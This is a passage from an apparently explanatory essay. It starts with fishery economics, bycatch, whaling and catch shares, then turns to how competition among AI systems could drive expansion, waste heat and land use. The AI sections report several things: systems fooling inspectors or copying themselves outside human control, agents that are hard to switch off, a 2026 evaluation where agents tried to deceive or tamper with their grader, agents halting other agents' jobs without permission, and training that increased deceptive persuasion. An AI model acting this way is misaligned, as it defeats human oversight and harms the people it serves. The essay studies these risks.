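| Open access | 32 | 200 | 64 | 0 | 6.4% |

The table includes a row for two owners because the threat model involves several powerful competitors rather than open access. If *n* owners each choose their own number of boats and take the others' boats as given, the total is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the open-access figure. Even two owners run too many boats for this bystander. The second and third owners together account for half of the extra boats that competition adds.

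As the fish become scarce, boats stop making money and newcomers stay away, which in this example keeps the stock from settling below 200. The bystander has no such protection, because fishers lose nothing as it disappears. Johnston, writing about the rule that whoever catches an animal owns it, calls the belief that open access causes collapse generally false. Open access can destroy a stock, but Johnston thinks cycles are more likely.

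In this example, competition decides whether a bystander species survives only if the species can withstand more than 16 boats but fewer than 32. A species that can withstand only 10 dies out even with a single owner, and one that can withstand 40 survives even under open access.

### When a single owner is no safer

The single owner in the example is patient. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a less patient owner may profit from destroying the whole stock. In *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, Munro and Sumaila (2015) explain that fish left in the sea are an investment that grows as they reproduce. If other investments grow faster, the owner can earn more by catching the fish now and investing the proceeds.

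In the simplest case, a fish costs the same to catch however few are left. The owner then keeps the stock at the level where

*r*(1 − 2*X/K*) = *δ*,

where *δ* is the yearly return on other investments. If *δ* is larger than *r*, no stock satisfies the equation, and extinction pays as long as the last fish sells for more than it costs to catch. Clark's more rigorous condition was that *δ* exceed 2*r*. A whale population that multiplies by 4% a year would meet it if other investments returned 10%.

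In the worked example, fish become more expensive to catch as they thin out, so no owner would pursue the last of them, but the bystander is still in danger. Under the full version of Clark's rule, which allows for those rising costs, the owner uses 16 boats if *δ* is zero, 20 if it is about 13%, and close to 32 if it is very high. An owner who could earn more than about 13% a year elsewhere would wipe out the bystander even without competition.

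Economists disagree about how often fishing a stock to extinction would be profitable in practice. In 2007 Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn argued that in real fisheries the most profitable stock size is larger than the one that gives the largest catch, which would leave little to fear from private owners. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the fear was "regrettably, not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered, in a comment with the same title, that nobody can assume extinction would result, even with a slow-growing stock and an impatient owner.

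Part of the dispute was about how the catch depends on fishing effort (*E*) and the size of the stock (*X*). If the catch is *qE<sup>α</sup>X<sup>β</sup>*, Clark showed that extinction never pays when *α* + *β* is greater than 1. When the sum is 1 or less, extinction pays at some combination of prices, costs and interest rates. Munro and Sumaila report that, for one of the fisheries, the optimists' own estimates of *α* and *β* added up to exactly 1. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) found a further danger for species that cannot recover once their numbers fall below some minimum. When such a stock is small enough, a sole owner can profit most by catching all that remains, whatever the interest rate.

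That argument concerns animals the owner can sell. Private owners have even less reason to spare an animal they can't sell, because the value people place on its existence brings them no income.

### Porpoises, turtles and seabirds

*Protecting marine mammals, turtles, and birds by rebuilding global fisheries* (Burgess, McDermott and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to showing how many real bystanders are in the range where competition determines the outcome. The researchers calculated how far deaths would have to fall for each of 20 populations harmed by bycatch to stop declining. They compared this with the cuts in fishing that would maximize long-term profit from 4,713 fish stocks, which supply more than three-quarters of the world's catch. The cut for the median stock was 52%, close to the 50% in Gordon's model.

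Fishing for maximum profit would stop the declines of about half of the 20 populations studied, with a range of 7 to 13 in 95% of the simulations. This count includes populations that would stop declining only if fishers gave up a little more profit, at most a further 5%. Many of the others could recover only if fishers gave up more than half of their profit or became much better at avoiding them. One turtle population and one seabird population would probably keep declining even with no bycatch. The calculation covers only populations with enough data and assumes that bycatch falls in proportion to fishing. Overfishing also has causes besides rivalry, such as government subsidies for fuel and boats, so rivalry probably explains less than half of the declines.

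The vaquita, a small porpoise found only in the northern Gulf of California, is close to extinction. Vaquitas drown in gillnets, long walls of nylon mesh that fishers set for shrimp and finfish and, illegally, for a large fish called the totoaba. The totoaba's swim bladder can sell for up to $10,000 in Asia, according to *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area* (Martinez and Morland, 2026). The vaquita population fell from around 600 in 1997 to between 7 and 10 in 2025.

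In 2015 Mexico banned gillnets throughout the vaquita's range and set aside $74 million to compensate fishers. Jaramillo-Legorreta, Cardenas-Hinojosa and colleagues (2019), in *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise (Phocoena sinus)*, counted the animals' clicks with underwater recorders. They found no evidence that the ban had slowed the decline, which averaged 46% a year over the next three years. Totoaba fishing is close to pure open access because nobody can own a share of an illegal catch, so a fisher who holds back leaves the fish to someone else.

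Rivalry still explains only part of the loss. A vaquita population can grow by at most 4–6% a year, so a decline of 46% a year means nets were killing about half the animals annually, roughly ten times what the population could bear. Halving the number of nets would not have saved the species by then, but it would have done more good earlier. *Exploring Trade-Offs between Fisheries and Conservation of the Vaquita Porpoise (Phocoena sinus)* gives an estimate of 245 animals in 2008, which implies a fall of about 8% a year since 1997. Half as many deaths would have slowed that to 1–2%. This arithmetic is rough because the true number in 2008 could have been anywhere from 68 to 884. It suggests that a single profit-seeking owner would eventually have lost the vaquita too, though hundreds might still be alive today.

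In October 2026 Mexico cut the area of the gillnet ban by 86%. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the change would let fishers make a better living while protecting wildlife. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who helped run the acoustic survey, told Martinez and Morland that a smaller area could concentrate enforcement where vaquitas still live. Gerardo Ceballos said the government was giving in to pressure from interested groups. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Aims to Halt Mexico’s Vaquita Protections Rollback* (2026) reports that three environmental organisations have since asked a court to suspend the new rules.

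### Whales

Antarctic whaling is a clear case of a race, though it is not evidence about harm to bystanders, because whalers wanted the animals they killed. After the Second World War, the International Whaling Commission set a single yearly limit for the whole Antarctic, and national fleets competed to take as much of it as they could before the season closed. The commission counted the catch in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales, which encouraged crews to go after the largest animals. The whaling countries agreed to divide the limit among themselves only in 1962, when few blue whales were left. Industrial whaling reduced Antarctic blue whales from more than 200,000 to a few hundred.

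Whales reproduce so slowly that Clark's argument applies to them, and a single impatient company might have done the same damage more gradually. Commercial rivalry also did not cause all of the damage. Soviet fleets, which worked to state production targets, killed well over 100,000 whales that they never reported.

In 1982 the commission's members voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. A few countries objected or continued under exemptions, but catches fell steeply and many humpback populations have since recovered strongly. Competitors can therefore agree to stop, though most of the countries that voted for the ban no longer had a whaling industry.

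### Catch shares

When only the total catch is limited, fishers still race one another for it. Before 1995, halibut fishers in much of Alaska crammed their whole year's fishing into two or three days, because each boat's catch depended on how much it could land before the fleet reached the limit. Catch shares are meant to remove that pressure by giving each fisher, community or cooperative a fixed share of the total, often with the right to sell it. Each shareholder then gains if the stock grows.

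Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested the idea on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its previous record. About 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the rate among those with catch shares was about half the rate among the rest.

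Governments may have chosen healthier fisheries for the reform, and most of the cases were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. The researchers therefore matched catch-share fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or for related fish. The difference in collapse rates shrank from 13.7 percentage points in a simple comparison to about 7, with a further gain of around half a point for each year under the new system. That yearly gain roughly cancelled the worldwide trend towards collapse. The researchers estimated that only 9% of fisheries would have been in collapse by 2003 if all had switched in 1970.

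The matching can't rule out that the countries that adopted catch shares were also better at enforcing rules. The study also can't separate the effect of the shares from the effect of the scientific catch limit that comes with them, and many of the comparison fisheries had no effective limit. The measure of collapse is crude, because catches can fall for reasons other than a shortage of fish.

In a 2010 follow-up paper, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues acknowledged that later research had both supported and challenged the result. One challenge came from the ecologist Timothy Essington, who in 2010 compared 15 North American catch-share programmes with other fisheries or with their own past. Catches and fishing pressure became steadier from year to year, but fish stocks were on average no larger. The only average that clearly improved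 was the share of the catch that fishers threw back, which fell. This helps bystanders, since much of what fishers discard is bycatch.

### Land

Open access explains less of the damage on land, where most species are losing their habitat to people who own or control it. Competition acts through prices there instead. Many farmers growing the same crop will keep clearing land as long as the crop sells for more than it costs to grow. A single seller would grow less to keep the price up. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and each tonne costs the same to grow, that seller would grow half as much and leave the rest of the land uncleared. But this depends on what the seller wants. The planners who drained the Aral Sea, for example, had no competitors either, and they had no reason to hold back because they were trying to produce more cotton rather than earn more from it.

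## Why competing AI systems would keep expanding

The Soviet cotton planners and the fishing fleets expanded on purpose, but competition could make AI systems expand even if neither the systems nor their designers want them to. If the systems that obtain more energy, chips and land are also copied more, they will eventually outnumber the rest. Most of the support for this idea is theoretical, and the relevant experiments are small.

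### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must leave more successors than others. These conditions don't require genes, and web browsers met them. Companies offered different browsers and built each version on the last, and users left Internet Explorer for Chrome. Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

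AI systems also seem to meet the conditions for selection. Companies and armies want different systems for different jobs, developers reuse the code, data and designs of earlier models, and customers use some models far more than others. Selection works faster when generations are shorter. Hendrycks imagines millions of AI generations in a human lifetime, with systems rewriting their own code. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* counts each cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which gives only 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one.

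The argument so far shows only that the population of AI systems will change. Hendrycks also argues that it will become more selfish, by which the paper means that systems will behave in ways that spread their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. A system that is hard to switch off also tends to last longer. Competition favours expansion too, because a system that controls more money and machines usually does its job better, which gives its owner a reason to let it have them.

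Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be the share of its earnings that a system spends on getting more computing power, and *w* the number of successors it leaves. *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* over all systems, and *d* is any change in *z* that designers make between a system and its successors. Then

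Δ*Z* = cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*wd*)/*W*.

The covariance cov(*w*, *z*) is positive when systems that spend more on growth leave more successors. E(*wd*) is the average of *w* times *d*, so it reflects what designers do.

For example, suppose half of all systems spend 90% of their earnings on growth and leave 1.2 successors each, while the other half spend 70% and leave one. The average share spent on growth rises from 80% to 80.9% in a generation. If designers lower the share by one percentage point in every successor, the average falls to 79.9% instead. This small correction is enough to prevent the rise here, but designers have to agree on it and repeat it in every generation. If only the makers of the slower-growing systems apply it, the average still rises, to about 80.5%.

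### Whether human choice prevents this

The natural objection to this argument is that people decide which AI systems to copy. Breeders have made dogs and cattle tamer over thousands of years, and developers have even more control than breeders because they can test, retrain or delete a model.

Hendrycks replies that the people choosing between AI systems are also competing. A company that picks a safer but slower system loses business to one that picks a faster system, and developers with weaker designs imitate stronger ones. Careful developers can therefore improve their own products without improving AI systems as a whole. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop this process. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, the paper compares IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, with modern models that learn by themselves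 and are much harder to understand. This comparison shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept systems that take resources for themselves, because owners would notice the higher electricity bills.

People also reward AI systems that look good to them, whether or not those systems serve them well. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao work through an example in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. An AI system that serves people makes 10% fewer copies of itself than it otherwise could. People inspect the systems, get one judgement in ten wrong, and cut the copies of any system they judge to be self-serving. A system can instead fool the inspectors, which reduces its copies by 15%, or copy itself outside the channels that people control, which reduces them by 20%. Genuine service spreads fastest only if the penalty is between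 about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Systems that ignore people spread faster if the penalty is weaker, and systems that pretend to serve them spread faster if it is stronger, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake. If pretending reduced a system's copies by less than serving did, no penalty would make genuine service spread fastest.

These costs are invented, but AI systems sometimes try to fool their evaluators. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

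Even perfect control over which systems multiply would not by itself prevent expansion. People choose which cattle breed, yet the total mass of livestock now far exceeds that of wild mammals. Farmers cleared forests for cattle because customers wanted meat and milk, and the cattle's docility did not help the wild animals that lived there. AI systems that do exactly what their customers ask could also multiply to meet demand. The objection is therefore much stronger against systems that defy people to spread than against expansion in general, though people who still control the systems can decide that they have enough of them.

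### The production web

Critch calls the network of self-sufficient automated companies the "production web". The story of how it forms, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, suggests how ordinary business could carry expansion past that point. In the story, competing technology firms sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that hold back from using it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities make deals with each other faster than any human could.

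The companies then switch from banks, which are too slow for them, to digital currencies, and governments lose the records of their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content, and it is hard to sue anyone because goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time people agree that the companies are a danger, the factories are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to close them.

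Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Each version ends with the companies using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold back one member. Similarly, shutting down one automated company would send its customers to its rivals, so Critch wants people to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on each system's goals.

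The best explanation for why a company loyal to its shareholders would end up harming them is that consulting people takes time. Such a company could invest as hard as its rivals and spend the proceeds on keeping its shareholders alive, and its automated manager could warn the board. But each board, afraid of falling behind, might tell its manager to consult it less, while wishing that all the other boards would do the opposite. Decisions would then drift away from what the owners want, even though no system had disobeyed them.

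How much a company loses by not reinvesting all its profits depends on the kind of competition. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, while an equally large rival pays part of its profits to people and grows by 19%. After 50 years the first company is only about one and a half times as large as the second, and the second survives as long as companies can keep what they own. The gap matters much more when the fastest bidder wins a whole contract, or when a larger company can seize a smaller one's land. But paying people does little to limit expansion in this example, since the slower company still grows about 6,000-fold. Only a company that stopped growing would limit its own use of resources, and its rivals would then be thousands of times larger.

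### Humans and AI as two populations

The production web has no equations, so it is hard to tell which parts of it matter. Lo and Zhao mathematically model a related process, in which AI systems multiply and may or may not do anything for people. Each system has a fixed amount of computing power, and either spends some of it serving people or uses all of it to copy itself. In a normal generation, a self-serving system leaves *m* copies and one that serves people leaves *m*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the fraction of copies it gives up by serving people.

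With probability *p*, a failure strikes every system of the same design at once, perhaps because of a fault in their shared software or a loss of power. Each system then leaves *h*<sub>A</sub> copies through its own ability to recover. Human help adds *h*<sub>H</sub> copies for any system that receives it. Assume for now that people help all the systems that serve them and no others. If a share *f* of a design's systems serve people, the design's long-run growth rate is

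*p* log(*h*<sub>A</sub> + *f h*<sub>H</sub>) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *fc*)).

Serving people works like an insurance premium. It costs some copies in every normal generation and saves some when a failure comes. Growth is fastest at

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>,

or at zero or one if the formula gives a number outside that range. If a failure strikes in 5% of generations and serving costs 10%, a design that cannot recover by itself grows fastest when half of its systems serve people. The better a design can recover without help, the less it gains from serving.

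Each AI system also gets less human help as the number of systems grows. If people can restore only a fixed total of *H* copies after a failure, and *N* systems share that help, then *h*<sub>H</sub> = *H*/*N*. The table continues the example with *H* = 1,000 and *h*<sub>A</sub> = 0.1.

| AI systems | Copies that human help adds per system | Share serving people at which the design grows fastest |
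|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 40.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 6,000 | 0.17 | 0% |

Service to people disappears at about 5,300 systems because there are then too many for human help to make a difference to any of them. This happens even though nobody has become careless and the technology has not improved. The loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without people, which requires *p* log *h*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*) log *m* > 0. In the example, *m* must be above about 1.13.

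The assumption that people will help the systems that serve them is also doubtful. Finding out which systems do this takes effort, and if people help at random, a system gains nothing by serving them. Careful checking is a public good. It leads systems to behave better, which benefits even people who never check, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others.

To work out what this means for human survival, Lo and Zhao give the human population a growth rate per generation of

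*γ* + *Λ*(*fβ*<sub>+</sub> − (1 − *f*)*β*<sub>−</sub>).

Here *γ* is human growth without AI, *β*<sub>+</sub> is the benefit from systems that serve people, and *β*<sub>−</sub> is the harm from those that don't. *Λ* is the strength of AI's effect on people, which rises with the number of AI systems per person. Checking systems carefully reduces a person's growth by *k*, and a share *κ* of the benefit goes only to those who check. The careful population outgrows the careless one only if *κΛfβ*<sub>+</sub> is greater than *k*. When everyone shares the benefit equally, *κ* is zero, so careful people become rarer until AI systems gain nothing by serving people. When *κ* is larger, careful checking can persist if enough people already do it, because their checking makes more systems worth rewarding.

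The human population falls towards zero if AI can outgrow humans without human help and the share of systems serving people stays below the share needed to keep the human population from falling. If *Λ* can rise without limit, that required share is *β*<sub>−</sub>/(*β*<sub>+</sub> + *β*<sub>−</sub>), or one half when a self-serving system does as much harm as a system serving people does good. The design in the table already falls below the required share with 1,000 systems. The share can fall below the requirement either because human help thins out or because careful checking disappears.

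The result changes if AI systems need people to restore them after failures. A shrinking human population then restores fewer systems, so the AI population collapses before it can eliminate people. Chance can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of a version where a larger human population can give more help, varying only when failures occurred. In 52% of them, the share of systems serving people rose above the required level within ten human generations.

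The bleak results depend on several assumptions. One is that people reward AI systems only after failures. If people also paid for good service in normal times, and the payment covered the cost *c*, every system would do best by serving them. Businesses already make such payments every day. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of values, and enough systems served people in 2.4% of them. With a reward worth 20% of a system's normal output, the figure rose to 36.4%. They warn that these are not probabilities of real outcomes, since nobody knows the true values. The rewards would stop if people lost the income to pay them.

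Human help is spread thinner only if systems have to share it. They have to share an engineer's hours, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao treat help as a patch in the version with the 1,000 histories. The argument about careful checking assumes that people inherit the habit and pay for it privately. But governments tax everyone to pay for food inspectors and could do the same for AI inspectors, although each country might still leave the work to others.

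The model also leaves out land, energy and food. It sets no limit on the number of AI systems, and it assumes that self-serving systems harm people by taking *β*<sub>−</sub> to be positive. The model therefore gives a reason to expect that AI systems would stop serving people as they multiplied, but not that this growth would be physically possible or would hurt anyone.

### Experiments with AI agents

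A direct test of expansion would let AI agents spend what they earned on more agents and machines, and would run long enough for the most successful kind of agent to take over. In the much more limited experiments below, the agents usually share a resource whose size the researchers have fixed, and they cannot use their winnings to multiply. These experiments can show whether agents overuse, waste or share what they have, but they provide little evidence about the growth of power stations and factories, which also depends on money, permits and construction.

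GovSim, a simulation presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to the fishery problem. Five AI agents shared a lake that started with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately chose how much to catch and then discussed the results. The remaining fish doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tons, but the stock collapsed for good if it fell below five tons. If each agent caught no more than ten tons a month, they could fish forever. The researchers also ran versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river, using the same arithmetic.

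Most of the 15 language models destroyed the resource almost immediately. The weakest agents took an average of 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, though they could have caught 120 tons each over the year by taking less at a time. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. That fell to 33.3% when a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined the group. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

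Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. The agents did better when reminded that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording). An agent that misjudges the arithmetic could ruin a lake even without rivals, so the experiment is weak evidence about rivalry. The models are also long out of date. Later simulations of this kind have added elected leaders, punishments and reputations, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses GovSim to study self-government.

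Newer models have a different problem when they share resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different person with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight allowance of AI computing too small for all of their jobs. In one example, the allowance was 100 million tokens (units of text) and the jobs needed 288 million.

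A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Many agents did nothing, and others used up the budget on jobs they never finished. Greed was not the main cause of the teams' poor results. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a separate test, agents often placed a group order before reading the others' messages.

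Another of their findings fits the selection argument better. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An operator who copied teams based only on their scores would therefore tend to copy the interference too, without having asked for it. Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether this happens. They also scored the whole team, so a high score does not mean that the interfering agent gained at the others' expense.

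Two other experiments found agents taking too little. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services that could complete up to eight of their requests. After all nine had seen the same record of past successes, they left capacity unused with all five models tested. Giving each agent in a group a different number reduced the loss. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that had received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes, and no agent did. In both experiments, copies of the same model reacted alike to the same information. Rival systems with different designs might lack this protection against overuse, since variety among the models made overloads worse in the earlier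 experiment with a scarce resource.

Experiments on persuasion give the clearest sign that training AI systems for success can produce behaviour nobody requested. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. They then trained the model on the winning messages and, in a second method, also on the audience's stated reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

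The table shows results for the second method. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version. The last two columns show the share of messages that another AI model flagged for misrepresenting products in the sales task, or for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Gain, in percentage points | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
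| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Across all the measures, which also included populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, harmful content increased in nine cases out of ten. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate. Like the simulated audience, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

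Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and Qwen misrepresented more products while gaining almost no sales, so success with the audience does not fully explain the increases. El and Zou also did not include a comparison without rivals. A monopolist training a model to maximize sales would have much the same incentive to exaggerate.

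## Harm through heat, land, air and water

Growth in power stations, factories and data centres becomes dangerous when it takes or spoils something that people need and machines can do without.

| | What people need | What machines need |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Air cool and dry enough for sweat to evaporate | Chips often run at 60–90 °C, but need cooler surroundings to carry off their heat |
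| Oxygen | About a fifth of the air; below about a tenth, most people pass out | None, and oxygen rusts their metal parts |
| Fresh water | A few litres a day to drink, and thousands of litres a day to grow food | Water for cooling and for making chips, much of which operators can reuse or take from the sea |
| Farmland | About 0.2 hectares of cropland each, plus pasture | None, though flat, open land is convenient to build on |
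| Sunlight | Enough for crops, which store less than 1% of it as food | Any amount; solar panels turn about 20% of it into electricity |

Of the needs in the table, oxygen is the least at risk, although Critch's stories of automated companies end with its loss. Burning all the coal, oil and gas listed in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) would use up about 4% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Someone who moves from the coast to Denver loses about four times as much oxygen from each breath. The carbon dioxide from all that fuel would do far more harm than the missing oxygen.

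### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 trillion watts (20 TW). Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, get almost the same number from a separate figure of 180,000 terawatt-hours for 2022. Spread over the Earth's surface, 20 TW comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air have a warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Direct heating is therefore negligible today, and an expansion of energy use that ran on coal or gas would do most of its damage through carbon dioxide.

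If energy use grew a hundredfold, the heat it releases would reach 4 watts per square metre, similar to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At a yearly growth rate *g*, multiplying energy use by *M* takes ln *M* / ln(1 + *g*) years. A hundredfold increase takes 156 years at 3% growth, but under seven years if energy use doubles every year.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the resulting warming from the balance between the heat that the Earth receives and the heat that it radiates into space:

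Δ*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub>[(1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*))<sup>1/4</sup> − 1].

Here *T*<sub>0</sub> is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and *Q* is the waste heat per square metre. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. *Q* is multiplied by 4 because the Earth's surface is four times as large as the disc that catches the sunlight. The formula takes a fourth root because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

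The formula gives a warming of 1.2 °C when *Q* is 4. Climate scientists expect more from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3 °C, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The formula leaves out such feedbacks, so its results are probably too low. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C and the simulations gave 0.44–0.54 °C.

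The table applies the formula to higher levels of energy use.

| Warming | Consequence | Energy use compared with today | Years at 3% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 °C | Serious climate change, once feedbacks add to it | 100 times | 156 | 6.6 |
| 6 °C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 510 times | 211 | 9.0 |
| 12 °C | Heat stress makes large areas uninhabitable for people | 1,060 times | 236 | 10.0 |
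| 42 °C | The Earth begins to lose its oceans to space | 4,300 times | 283 | 12.1 |
| 85 °C | The average surface temperature reaches boiling point | 10,800 times | 314 | 13.4 |

The consequences at 6, 12 and 42 °C come from studies that Balbi and Lingam cite. The growth rate affects the dates much more than the other inputs do. If the world used twice as much energy as it does now, every date in the 3% column would come only 23 years sooner. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) calculated that the Earth would be 12 °C warmer by 2370 at 2% annual growth and by about 2120 at 7%. The method used for the table gives the same dates.

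Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth's surface would boil after 67 years if all the world's energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres. But data centres used only 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That is about 0.3% of world energy use. If data centres' energy use grew by 15% a year from that level, it would take about 70 years to produce 4 watts of heat per square metre and about 100 years to make the Earth's surface boil.

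Neither rate is likely to last that long. Nachtrieb and Smith expect higher energy prices and more efficient computers to slow growth. Doubling energy use every year would also require machines that could build more machines with hardly any human labour, and no industry has such machines yet.

Heat could eventually limit the growth of AI systems on Earth, because chips become harder to cool as their surroundings warm. But the limit might come too late for people. As in an open-access fishery, each system would ignore most of the harm its growth did to the others. Even a single owner who cared only about machines would stop expanding too late, because machines can work at temperatures that kill people.

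### Solar panels and farmland

Solar power on the ground adds less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel turns part of the light into electricity, which becomes heat when someone uses it. The extra heat comes only from light that the darker panel absorbs but the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, a perfectly black panel turns all the light it absorbs into useful energy, and the extra heat is 30% of the energy used.

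Real panels save less, because they turn only about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and replaces cropland that reflects 20%. The extra heat is half the electricity output. On pale desert sand that reflects 40%, it is one and a half times the output. A nuclear power station releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so solar power still adds less heat, but sometimes only by a factor of two.

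People would run out of farmland long before the solar panels overheated the planet. At good sites on the ground, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over the year, according to Bardi's *The Limits to AIs*. Panels with 20% efficiency would turn that into 40 watts of electricity per square metre. Supplying the 20 TW the world uses now would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. Supplying a hundred times as much power would take 50 million square kilometres, about the area of all the world's cropland and pasture.

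Bardi, who wrote the essay with the AI system Claude, thinks AI systems and people could divide the land between them. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and poorly in cloudy forests and at high latitudes. Bardi estimates that 30–40% of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Covering the whole Sahara with panels could supply about 18 times the world's present energy use. That would meet demand for nearly a century if energy use grew 3% a year, but for only a little over four years if it doubled every year.

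The division would also have to survive competition. Bardi notes that solar developers want flat, accessible land near power lines, and a lot of farmland fits that description. A system trying to expand quickly might prefer a wheat field next to its factory to a sunnier site a thousand kilometres away. Even in Bardi's peaceful version, people live in the cloudier regions after machines have mined most of the remaining minerals, and may have to return to farming with much simpler technology. They survive but lose much of their ability to shape their future.

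Growth could instead move into space, where a solar panel receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, uninterrupted by night or clouds. Heat from computers in orbit would not warm the Earth, though energy beamed down to the ground would. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from it. In their simulation, however, panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100. The model leaves out agriculture, so the need for farmland does not limit the panels' spread. Space would protect people only if, before most farmland was gone, expanding there became cheaper than taking more of it.

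### Death as a by-product of industry

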